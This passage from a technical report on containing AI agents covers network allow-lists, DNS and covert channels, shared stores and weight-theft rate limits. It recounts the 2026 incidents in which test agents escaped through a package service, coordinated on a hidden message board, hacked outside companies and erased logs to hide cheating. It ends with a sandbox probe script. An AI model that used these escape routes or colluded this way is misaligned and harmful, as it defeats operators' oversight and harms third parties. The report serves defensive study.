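- On 23 December, AWS told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead of the service. Its public statement said that the service was working as expected, because Sandbox mode gives access to Amazon's S3 storage and needs DNS for that.
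- On 15 April 2026, a month after the public disclosure, AWS closed the channel after all.

How much the customer could lose depended on the cloud role they had given the session. The default role in AWS's starter kit could read all the storage in the customer's account and had full access to its stored secrets. A role limited to one storage folder would have left an intruder much less to steal.

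Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same leak to AWS in November 2025. AWS recommended its VPC mode, which connects the sandbox to a private network that the customer controls, and suggested adding a DNS firewall. The firewall seems essential, since Gebala reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that VPC mode still leaked data through DNS without one, though this is one engineer's test.

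AWS's *Network architecture* describes a firewall that checks domain lookups against an allow-list. In enforcement mode it blocks lookups of unlisted domains, but in observation mode it only logs them, so if an operator forgets to switch to enforcement mode, the firewall will record a leak without stopping it.

Even in enforcement mode, the firewall only partly solves the problem. If the list contains a wildcard such as `*.example.com`, the workload can put any text in place of the asterisk, and the owner of `example.com` receives it. Listing exact names prevents this, but the workload can still choose which permitted name to look up and when.

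Agents on ordinary laptops have had the same problem. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a high-severity flaw that Anthropic fixed in June 2025. Planted text could make the coding agent leak keys from a developer's machine through DNS lookups without asking for approval.

### Stores that several sandboxes share

Two sandboxes with no route to each other can still communicate if one can write to something the other reads, such as a package cache, a disk, an issue tracker or a log. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used their package proxy as a message board and divided up work there. Every sandbox needed the proxy, so the operator could not simply remove it from the allow-list.

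A staff chat can also become a shared store. After the February 2026 test in which an emailed prompt made Claude send out cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in their internal Slack to discuss it. One of them then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a canary string, which is distinctive text that would alert them if an agent picked up the prompt.

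A store can also carry an attack from one session to a later one. Anthropic expects more of these attacks as agents keep more between sessions, such as memory, instruction files and working folders. If an attacker plants an instruction in one of these, the agent reads it again every time it starts.

To limit this, the operator can give each task its own place to write and make everything shared read-only. The coding agent's mirror is read-only in this sense because it accepts only download requests. A download can still change the mirror if the mirror fetches missing packages on request. The first request for a rare package is slow and the next one is fast, so code in the second sandbox can use the delay to detect whether the package was already requested from the first. Stocking the mirror in advance removes this signal.

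### Hostile material from permitted sources

An allow-list that permits downloads from a site usually permits downloading anything strangers can publish there. That may include code that runs on the agent's machine or text that the model treats as instructions.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws in Claude Code that let a hostile repository run commands and steal API keys when a developer cloned and opened it. An allow-list that includes the Git server permits that download like any other. Anthropic says it received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. It now reads them only after the user accepts. If the user trusts a hostile project, its commands can still run.

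Checking a tool before installing it doesn't vet the data that will later pass through it. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a hostile README file into the model's input. A tool hosted by another company can also change after the operator has approved it. AWS's code sandbox came with more than 270 installed packages, according to BeyondTrust, and an attacker who compromised one could also run code inside the sandbox.

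For text, the main remedy is to have a small model inspect tool output before the agent's model reads it. Training models to resist planted instructions also helps. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, while attackers who could adapt and try 100 times succeeded in 5 to 6% of cases. The second figure is more relevant to a public site, where an attacker can publish as many pages as they like. Logs may not reveal the attack afterwards, because a misled agent's request looks like any other authorised request.

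In the running example, the bug report reaches the agent as part of its task, so no network rule applies to it at all.

### Timing and shared hardware

A request also carries information in its timing, even if the workload can't change its content. Suppose the agent may request only one fixed page, and the site's owner is working with whoever controls the agent. Each second, the agent either sends the request or doesn't, which gives the owner one bit. A 32-byte key has 256 bits, so it takes just over four minutes to send.

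The proxy can narrow this channel by releasing at most one request a minute, on the minute. Sending the key then takes more than four hours, and the coding agent's pod shuts down after one hour. But the limit also applies to the agent's legitimate requests, which most operators would find intolerable.

Other channels, such as the shared memory counters in the GPU partitions described earlier, don't use the network. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to reduce such channels between an agent's virtual machine and its host. Airlock prevents the host from seeing the memory that carries the agent's requests, and stops one kind of direct call from the virtual machine's kernel to the host. The virtual machine must still contact the host to read the settings of some simulated devices, and it could encode data in those reads. Processor counters and competition for shared hardware also remain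 as channels.

A tester can find a covert channel and measure its speed, but can't prove that none exist. Proving that would require a complete list of the workload's effects on its surroundings and of everyone who could observe them, and Lampson doubted that anyone could make such a list. Operators can remove some observers by giving the workload its own machine, or slow a known channel, but they still have to plan for a small leak.

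### How long a theft takes

How much a small leak matters depends on what an intruder wants to take. The time needed is

t = S/r,

where S is the size of the data and r is the rate at which it leaves. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) a second, it takes 8 × 10⁵ seconds, or about 9 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, it takes 10⁸ seconds, or about 3 years.

| Data | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second | Time at 10 kilobytes a second |
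|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds |
| A project's source code | 50 megabytes | 40 seconds | 83 minutes |
| A large model's weights | 1 terabyte | 9 days | 3 years |

Rate limits protect bulk data but not secrets. A limit strict enough to delay the theft of a key by even one day would allow about three bits of traffic per thousand seconds, too little for any working system. Operators instead have to keep keys out of the sandbox or make them expire when the task ends. The source code of an ordinary project is also too small for a rate limit to protect.

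The formula gives defenders of model weights a real advantage, but both numbers in it can change. A thief can reduce S by compressing the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies this threat and discusses making weights harder to compress as one defence. If a thief could shrink a terabyte tenfold, sending it would take about four months instead of three years. An operator should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

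A limit on total traffic gives a simpler guarantee. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A rate limit gives the same guarantee for a fixed period. At 10 kilobytes a second, sending out 10 gigabytes takes about 12 days.

An allow-list still has to let the model's answers reach customers. Suppose 100,000 people use the service at once and each receives 200 bytes of text a second. The service then has to send out 20 megabytes a second, enough to carry a terabyte in 14 hours. A thief who took all that capacity would cut off every user and attract attention immediately, but one who took 1% of it would finish in 58 days. A rate limit high enough to serve these users would therefore slow a theft but not prevent it, giving the operator a few weeks to detect it through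 monitoring.

There are several ways to tighten the limit without cutting users off:

- *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers, since text generally compresses much better than weights. For the most capable models it goes further. The model would only answer questions from a weaker model, within a strict limit on bits, and the weaker model would write the full text for the user.
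- *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests limits inside the data centre. If the servers that hold the weights are physically separate from those that assemble and send the final output, they need only enough bandwidth for the core model's own output.
- *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving a model server match an incoming request. A thief would then need somebody outside to send requests, and the operator could identify that person through customer checks.

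Anthropic has used bandwidth limits since at least May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It described the limits as "preliminary" and as one of more than 100 controls that protect its model weights. Its systems can block unusual traffic that might be a theft. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had broken into much of its systems could hardly finish stealing the weights before being caught. It also found that introducing the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

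The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, lists egress bandwidth limits among ten controls on the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six, so this later account is even harder to assess. According to the summary, the protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. Sophisticated insiders matter particularly here because somebody with the right access could raise the limit.

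### What a strict list costs

With access to its three allowed hosts, the coding agent can fix a bug using libraries already on the mirror. It can't read online documentation, search the web, install a package released that morning, or run a test that calls an outside service. Some of its wrong guesses will pass the tests.

Operators widen their allow-lists to keep sandboxes useful. According to BeyondTrust, AWS said it left DNS open in its sandbox because access to S3 was a key customer requirement. The documentation for Claude's code tool says its default list balances usefulness with security and warns that some advanced features may not work. Embrace The Red objects that users may assume a setting called "package managers only" is safe, and the October 2025 case supports this concern.

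Allow-lists also tend to grow. A missing entry stops somebody's work, and that person asks for an exception the same day, but nobody asks to remove an unnecessary entry because it causes no visible trouble. Giving every new entry an owner and an expiry date would correct this, since the owner would have to ask again to keep the entry.

Full isolation is much more burdensome than an allow-list. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible for its own work within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of some of its systems under extreme security and was running workloads in them to measure how much productivity it lost. It has not published the result, but it plans to move systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. That seems the right place to start, because a model server needs to connect to far fewer destinations than a research team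 does.

An operator can sometimes avoid widening the list by splitting the task between two sessions. The first has web access but no private data, and it reads the documentation and writes notes. The second has the source code and the notes but no web access. Anthropic warns that planted text can gain authority this way if the second agent trusts a fellow agent's notes more than a web page. The operator should treat the notes as untrusted and keep the second session on its three hosts. The split requires extra model calls, and it works poorly when the agent learns what it needs to look up only after starting on the code.

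## What failed in the containment incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI reached the internet through a package service that their test environment permitted, then broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The service was much like the mirror on the coding agent's allow-list. The fullest account is OpenAI's August technical report.

### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software. It had trained the research model, which did most of the damage, to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and return a piece of secret text called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

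The environment therefore had to contain the agents by itself. Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. The containers installed software from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could connect to the internet to fetch packages.

| Control | What happened | Class of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate container for each run | Agents in different runs exchanged messages through Artifactory | Shared credential that also allowed writing |
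| Boundary of the test container | Two agents gained root on the virtual machine around it | Not specified |
| Block on direct outbound connections | It held | None reported |
| Artifactory's limits on what it fetches | Agents made it send requests to addresses they chose | Server-side request forgery |
| Artifactory's administrator login | Agents became administrators in June and again in July | Faulty check of a credential; later, unsafe handling of package data |
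| Container around Artifactory | Agents gained root on the host | Publicly known kernel flaw |

Server-side request forgery is a weakness that lets a client make a server send requests to destinations the client chooses. The requests come from the server, so a firewall applies the server's permissions to them.

OpenAI blocked its agents from connecting directly to the internet but left open an indirect path through Artifactory, a package service. On 9 July, the network controls blocked a connection attempt by an agent with root on its virtual machine, presumably because they ran somewhere the agent couldn't change them. The agent then went through Artifactory. After a rebuild of Artifactory in early July, the first outside page that agents reached was a public bug tracker, which a package service has no reason to contact. A firewall that limited Artifactory to package registries would have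 blocked that request.

The agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. They combined these with previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster and copied four private code repositories. Some of Hugging Face's access limits worked. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a server's temporary credential, but the credential allowed it to read only that server's own records, and its requests for the cluster's secrets failed.

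The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. One replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with its own to get a test target to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. Pinning images to a hash, as the coding agent's pod does, should defeat this kind of substitution.

### The warnings before 19 July

On 12 May, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file its task needed. Others found the note and replied, and the exchange grew into a message board. The agents didn't have to exploit a software flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same credential. By 26 May, agents could also reach the internet through Artifactory, and OpenAI then had several chances to notice.

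| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of internal network ports | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and staff found signs of an intruder with administrator rights | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they had found |
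| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Monitoring flagged unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The decision of 27 June seems the hardest to defend. The responders had correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

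To fix the particular flaw in July, staff removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. But the rebuilt Artifactory could still reach the internet, and it had other flaws. Agents were online again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests restarted. They soon had a new message board, this time made of folder names. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the server without patching a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel. A publicly known kernel flaw later gave agents control of the host.

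Much of the damage inside OpenAI came after the alert at 12:03 on 19 July. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's secrets store, and by 16:00 they had root on a host. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. On the same day, a different unreleased model in a separate run found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used it to become an administrator again. Closing the original flaw would not have prevented this, because a copied signing key remains usable until the operator replaces it.

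OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It had software that monitors models' written reasoning but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

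ExploitGym's creators say that some tasks may be impossible, but nobody has shown that all 198 are. The figure also doesn't prove that impossibility itself caused the agents to break out, because agents work longer on tasks they haven't solved, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the more reasoning they did. Either way, the agents had a reason to test their containment and thousands of runs in which to do it.

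Training had made this more likely. In some training tasks a tool was missing or broken, and models earned a reward when they tampered with the environment to get around the problem. Such probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. That model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board was available.

Many agents continued after they had the flag. They had read in ExploitGym's public paper and code that the scoring also checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so they searched Hugging Face for the intended solution. OpenAI's version of the scoring had no such check, so the break-in didn't raise these agents' scores.

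An operator can reduce this pressure by removing broken tasks and giving the agent an acceptable way to stop. Instructions may also help. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the system prompt and surrounding software from its products cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in the best case. Unlike a firewall outside the sandbox, this protection depends on the model following the prompt.

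### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, required microVMs for all workloads in that research environment and at first refused them all outbound access. It later removed Artifactory from the environment altogether. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also paused AI training for two weeks. The lasting changes to containment are:

- High-risk or untrusted code from models must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
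- Two separate layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure.
- High-risk workloads may have no internet access, either directly or through another service. Where a task needs web content, they may use only a cached copy.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the services that these workloads can still reach.
- Neither a workload nor a compromised service may change its own network limits.

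The virtual machines alone would not have stopped the agents, because the agents could reach Artifactory from inside one. The ban on indirect access matters most because it covers the route they took. As an exception, research workloads outside the high-risk group may fetch live pages through the cache service if OpenAI approves the case, and each approval adds a route that somebody has to check.

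### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic's models also attacked outside organisations during tests, but they didn't have to break out of containment because the test machines had internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tests, which an outside company, Irregular, had built. Anthropic believed that the machines were offline, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude was also told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

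The three incidents involved six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package mentioned earlier, which ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
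- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

No network controls were in place. The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, so the damage fell on outsiders. Luck and the models' conduct both helped limit it. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but continued.

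The first of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until July. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopping its cyber tests on the first day of the review and identifying all three incidents by the second. The two affected organisations it could initially reach had noticed nothing. Trying to connect from inside the test machine before the first run would probably have exposed the mistake.

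Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training. That judgement favours Anthropic's product, but the open connection supports it. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a harsher account, describing a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: they explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

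It now asks outside testers to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Testers also have to confirm that each task has a solution and write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"). If testers falsely tell the model that it is offline, it has a reason to treat real systems as fictional.

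Anthropic later found a fourth case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four occurred in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Green also mentions a Google case in which Gemini did minor damage to websites.

### A gap in OpenAI's DNS filtering

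OpenAI's July reforms did not close every route. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify the person behind a blog post. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy refused the connection.

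The sandbox could still look up public domain names, and the agent used these DNS lookups to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question got an answer, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and in four it asked for other ways to reach the web.

The DNS filter and the automatic shutdown failed, but the stored copy and the proxy did not. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, partly because they were unsure whether it should have stopped.

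OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It won't resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

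The harm was far smaller than in July, since the agent only asked a chatbot some questions. But the reward signal in training had already penalised this behaviour, and the agent did it anyway. OpenAI's safety case rested on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did catch this one, but that was of limited use while the run continued.

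### Anthropic cuts live web access

In October, Anthropic disconnected its own tests from the live web. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Southern says the change covers internal evaluations, while Europa Press, in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), says it covers all evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

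Anthropic's decision to replace the live web with stored pages addresses a different problem from the open connection in Irregular's tests. An agent allowed to browse can submit a form on a permitted site, and an allow-list of hosts won't prevent it. Limiting request methods would stop only some of these actions, so removing the live web is simpler. The tests become less realistic, since a stored page can't respond to an agent as a live one does. Anthropic also has to close DNS, or the tests will have the same gap OpenAI found in September.

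### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In AISI's cyber tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, the 19 unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 4 and 15%. The tests involved models from more than one company, so the figure is not a rate for any single model.

The agents took unauthorised actions while looking for a way into a simulated network and its flag. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them. In one, it reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, tried to get around account-recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside network services. In the other, it used a public tunnelling service, which gives outsiders a route to a program on a private machine. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos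 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions.

The model stayed in its sandbox, so the 8% figure measures how agents behave without an allow-list rather than how often they escape. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute found no resulting real-world harm. An allow-list limited to the practice targets would have blocked the registrations and the tunnel, because both needed outside services. The figure therefore supports using an allow-list, but it can't show how well one would work against the same agents.

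The institute's figure is also not comparable with Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006. Anthropic's review looked for unauthorised access to real systems, whereas the institute also counted lesser actions. Anthropic's total probably also includes many runs in which the connection was closed.

### Configuration errors or a limit of sandboxing?

One view is that these were ordinary mistakes. Alderson criticises two of OpenAI's proxy settings. One blocked POST requests, apparently assuming this would stop agents from writing to the internet, but GET requests can carry data too. The other allowed a whole domain of Microsoft's cloud storage, where any customer can rent space. Alderson grants that OpenAI may have had reasons it hasn't explained.

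The companies' own accounts support the view that these were ordinary security failures. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential, let a package service reach the whole internet, and restarted tests two days after finding an intruder in that service. Anthropic did not check that a test meant to be offline actually was. The remedies are using separate credentials, setting firewall rules for supporting services, installing patches promptly and testing each connection, all of which security teams did long before language models existed.

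Green asks whether sandboxing can be enough against capable agents, though he presents himself mainly as assessing other people's arguments. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he points out that the instructions agents left in the package cache changed what the recipients did. He argues that if the cache were replaced by email, Slack or shared documents, both parts of a worm would be present, a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes it on. OpenAI's alignment team has shown that models will spread self-copying instructions, but Green knows of no case outside a test.

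OpenAI's records include a case where one agent influenced another even though their containers were separate throughout. One agent had concluded in its reasoning that it should not attack Hugging Face's real systems, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

Doubters can also cite the escapes at Trail of Bits. Schneier quotes the researcher's point that even a harmless feature such as a display gives an agent more code to attack. CoSAI takes a middle position by distinguishing reach from authority, and it expects capable agents to probe their boundaries. Early versions of Mythos Preview, for example, searched for credentials in the files that describe running processes.

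There is a good case that configuration was to blame for much of this. The Trail of Bits agent escaped from a general-purpose virtual machine but not from Firecracker. The Artifactory flaws were new, but a firewall outside Artifactory could have confined even an agent that exploited all of them. An operator can also give each task its own package cache, so that agents can't use a shared one as a message board.

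Critics reply that somebody has to get all of this right every day. OpenAI had two months between the July attack and the September leak, and good reason to be careful. Anthropic's review found that models had used various misconfigurations in its own sandboxes, though none led to a compromise outside. Even the firewall around Artifactory might have left a gap, because the agents stored stolen credentials in somebody's account on a public platform for software packages and images, and a package service may need to reach that kind of site.

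The evidence favors the view that poor configuration caused the 2026 incidents. Every case with a detailed public account involved a route that the operator had left open or failed to restrict. None of these incidents tested a carefully closed sandbox, so they don't show that one would have held. For a test run that needs only practice targets and a model server, closing the remaining routes is practical and would have prevented the attacks on outsiders described here. Green's worm is harder to deal with. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so it can't do its job if the operator closes that channel.

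## Testing, monitoring and shutting down

The coding agent's pod, proxy and firewall rules have so far only been configured. Before the first job, the operator should try every forbidden route from inside the sandbox and confirm that it is blocked. Once jobs are running, the operator also needs to be able to detect a failed control and stop the job quickly.

### Harmless probes from inside the sandbox

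A blocked request fails in much the same way as a request to a server that is down, so the probes need targets that would respond if the route were open. The operator sets up a small web server outside the organisation's network, with an IPv4 and an IPv6 address, and a domain whose name server the operator also runs. Aident AI's vendor guide, *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, recommends probing only servers that the tester controls, from a disposable sandbox with the production rules but no production credentials.

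This script runs in the agent's container once the operator has filled in the two test addresses:

```bash
status() { curl -s -g -o /dev/null -m 5 -w '%{http_code}\n' "$@"; }

status --noproxy '*' "http://$TEST_IPV4/"         # 1
getent hosts "test$RANDOM.probe.example.org"      # 2
status --noproxy '*' http://169.254.169.254/      # 3
status --noproxy '*' "http://[$TEST_IPV6]/"       # 4
touch /usr/bin/probe                              # 5
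status https://www.probe.example.org/             # 6
status -d '' https://packages.example.com/pypi/   # 7
status https://packages.example.com/pypi/         # 8
```

The `status` function prints the code of the web server's reply, or `000` if there was none.

| Line | What it tries | Expected | What another result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outside address, directly | `000` | The network rules are not in force |
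| 2 | A lookup of an outside name | No output | The pod can reach a DNS server, so data can leave in lookups |
| 3 | The cloud metadata address | `000` | The job may be able to get cloud credentials |
| 4 | An outside address over IPv6 | `000` | The rules cover only IPv4 |
| 5 | A write to a system folder | "Read-only file system" | The read-only setting is missing |
| 6 | An unlisted host, through the proxy | `000` | The proxy does not enforce the list |
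| 7 | An upload to the package mirror | `403` | The proxy checks the host but not the method |
| 8 | A permitted download | `200` | The network or proxy is broken |

If line 8 fails, the other requests may have failed for the same reason, so the operator has to repair the connection and start again. If line 1 gets a reply, the cluster may have no software that enforces the rules. According to the Kubernetes Agent Sandbox documentation, such clusters silently ignore network policies.

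Some expected results also need to be checked against logs. On line 2, the lookup may leave the sandbox even if no answer comes back, so the operator should search the name server's log for the random name. On line 7, the mirror may have sent the `403`, and only the proxy's log shows whether the proxy refused the request.

Line 3 omits the `curl` option in Aident AI's version that treats error replies as failures, because any status code means that something answered. When Amazon's metadata service requires a session token, it returns an error to requests without one. Aident AI's test would then report the address as blocked even though the job can reach it.

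A successful connection can mislead too. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes Hawk, the non-profit's platform for testing models. In one mode, the sandbox's connections succeed before the proxy has tried to reach the host, so a port scan shows every port as open, and only a reply from the test server proves that the route is open.

Anthropic's firewall script for Claude Code (CodeFactor hosts a copy) runs a short version of this test at start-up. It tries to connect to one forbidden site and to GitHub, and exits with an error if it can reach the forbidden site or can't reach GitHub. Hawk has no such automatic check yet. METR tells users to read the final network rules before a sensitive run. If the sandbox uses a proxy, the usual list of permitted domains is empty and the actual list is in the proxy's policy, so a user who reads only the usual list could wrongly conclude that the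 sandbox is offline.

### The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit

The script tests only what code inside the container can do, but an agent may also have tools that run elsewhere. Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for testing models, runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. AISI's *Sandboxing* points out that cutting off the container's network therefore doesn't affect Inspect's web-search tool. Docker likewise runs local tool servers on the host, outside the sandbox's virtual machine. An agent whose container passed all eight probes could still send source code out in a search query.

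AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* therefore classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling: which tools the model may call, and whether it may run code.
- Host: how well the sandbox keeps the model from escaping to the machine or damaging it.
- Network: which outside systems the model can contact.

An operator can set tooling, host and network isolation separately. A model that only answers exam questions needs no tools, so it hardly needs host isolation. A model in a hacking test gets almost every tool, so it needs strong host and network isolation. To test tooling isolation, the operator lists the tools the model actually receives and tries to call one that should be missing.

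AISI released the toolkit on 7 August 2025. It contains plugins for Docker Compose for simple set-ups, Kubernetes for larger simulated environments, and Proxmox for high-risk tests that need full virtual machines. A written protocol helps teams choose, and AISI expects a senior owner and a technical lead to decide case by case. METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopted the plugins with AISI's help. AISI has since published an Engineering Playbook that also matches containment to the risk of the work.

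Keeping Inspect outside the sandbox protects the model's credentials and the scoring, but Inspect still has to read the sandbox's output. AISI expects that agents may one day attack Inspect's code through that output. The damage would depend on what the process running Inspect can reach. In Hawk, which METR built on Inspect, that process has unrestricted outbound access because it installs packages and calls the model. An operator who copies this design should give the process its own allow-list.

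### How settings drift

A container that passed every probe on Monday may be online on Friday, although nobody decided to connect it. Inspect and Hawk both have safe defaults that a user can lose by customising something else:

- Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration has no network. If a user supplies a configuration file, perhaps only to raise the memory limit, it replaces the generated one completely. Docker's own default then gives the container internet access.
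- A Hawk task that leaves its main container undefined runs under gVisor. If the task's author defines the container but doesn't name a runtime, it normally runs under runc, directly on the host's kernel. Hawk's strict level prevents this.

Neither case produces an error. OpenAI adds that gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, each of which looked harmless to the person who made it. A job can also cause drift. Inspect blocks Docker sandboxes from writing to host folders by default, because an agent could rewrite the configuration file that later runs use.

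Operators should rerun the probes after any change to the image, kernel, runtime, proxy, network rules, credentials or tools, and also daily, since a cloud provider or another team may change something without telling them. If they save the output with the date and the version of each component, they can find the change that opened a route out. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for such gaps, which would cover routes that nobody thought to put in a script.

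### What clean runs prove

Running a probe 300 times proves little more than running it once, because the result usually stays the same until somebody changes a setting. Trial runs with a real agent vary, so a series of them gives some information about how often the containment fails.

Let *p* be the probability that it fails in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

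(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With any higher failure rate, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Clean runs | 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

After 300 test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. Much shorter series are very weak evidence that containment works. For example, after OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents were on the internet about 35 hours later.

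The runs also have to be independent. If repeated runs of a task tend to end the same way, as they may have in the 720 attacks on Anthropic's models, *n* should be closer to the number of tasks than to the number of runs.

Even these figures are optimistic if the agent searches for a way out. OpenAI's agents probed more on long runs and unsolved tasks, so a few hundred short runs on solvable tasks are weak evidence of what an agent will do on a long run with an impossible task. The agents also shared their methods, so one agent's discovery raised the failure rate of later runs.

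A clean result is more informative if the tester uses the worst conditions the operator expects. The tester gives the agent the longest time limit, the same shared services as in production and some tasks that have no solution, and tells it to escape in some of the runs. The result still applies only to the model tested, so a more capable model needs a new series of tests.

### Logs outside the workload's control

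The operator can't rely on any log that the workload can edit. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors read. An intruder with root access to the host could also alter logs stored there, so the operator should send each entry immediately to another machine, through an account that can add entries but not change them.

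| Log | Where to collect it | What should raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Refused connections | Cluster network, outer firewall | A burst from one job, or any attempt on the metadata address |
| Name lookups | DNS server | Any lookup from the agent's pod, which needs none |
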